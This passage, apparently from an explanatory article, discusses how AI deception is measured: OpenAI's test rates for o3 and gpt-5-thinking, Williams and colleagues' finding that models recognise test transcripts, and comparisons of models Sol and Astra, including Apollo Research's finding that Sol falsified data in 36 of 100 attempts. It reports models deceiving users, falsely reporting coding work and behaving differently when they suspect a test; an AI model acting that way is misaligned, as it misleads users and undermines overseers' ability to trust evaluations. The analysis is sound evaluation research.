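Rates are much higher in tests that put models in situations where deception is likely. In one test for OpenAI's GPT-5 report, researchers asked models questions about images but removed the images. OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. The rates were 61% and 11% when browsing tools were broken, and 47% and 17% on coding tasks with a hidden obstacle.

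These tests measure only how a model behaves once it is in a given situation. To estimate how much that situation adds to the model's overall rate of deception in deployment, we have to multiply the test result by the share of real conversations in which the situation arises. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a missing image, this kind of deception would add about 0.09 percentage points to o3's overall rate and 0.01 points to gpt-5-thinking's. Nobody has published that share for any of the situations tested.

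Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of existing tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This similarity to real use is the main advantage of simulating a deployment from real conversations. The advantage was smaller for Astra in coding work, where references to a possible test appeared in its reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

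Tests built from difficult cases don't reliably predict even whether a behaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's standard tests with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment and violence. The standard tests use real requests that earlier models had handled badly. Among the 13 cases where the flag rate later changed by at least half, the standard tests predicted the right direction in 7 and the simulation in 12. The comparison didn't include deception, but tests for deception are also commonly built from difficult cases.

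The measured gap between Sol and Astra depends heavily on the test. In the simulated coding work, Sol received 1.4 times as many mild flags as Astra and 2.1 times as many severe ones. OpenAI found that Sol's rate was four times Astra's in a test designed to provoke false reports about coding work, and ten times Astra's in a test with a missing search tool. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave both models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data. Sol did so in 36 of 100 attempts and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a ratio of more than 200.

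All of these tests favour Astra, which is some evidence that it is more honest. But the ratio ranges from 1.4 to over 200, so we can't tell how much less often Astra lies to its users. Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rate because it had only a few days for testing and because, in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, the model mentioned that it might be in a test.
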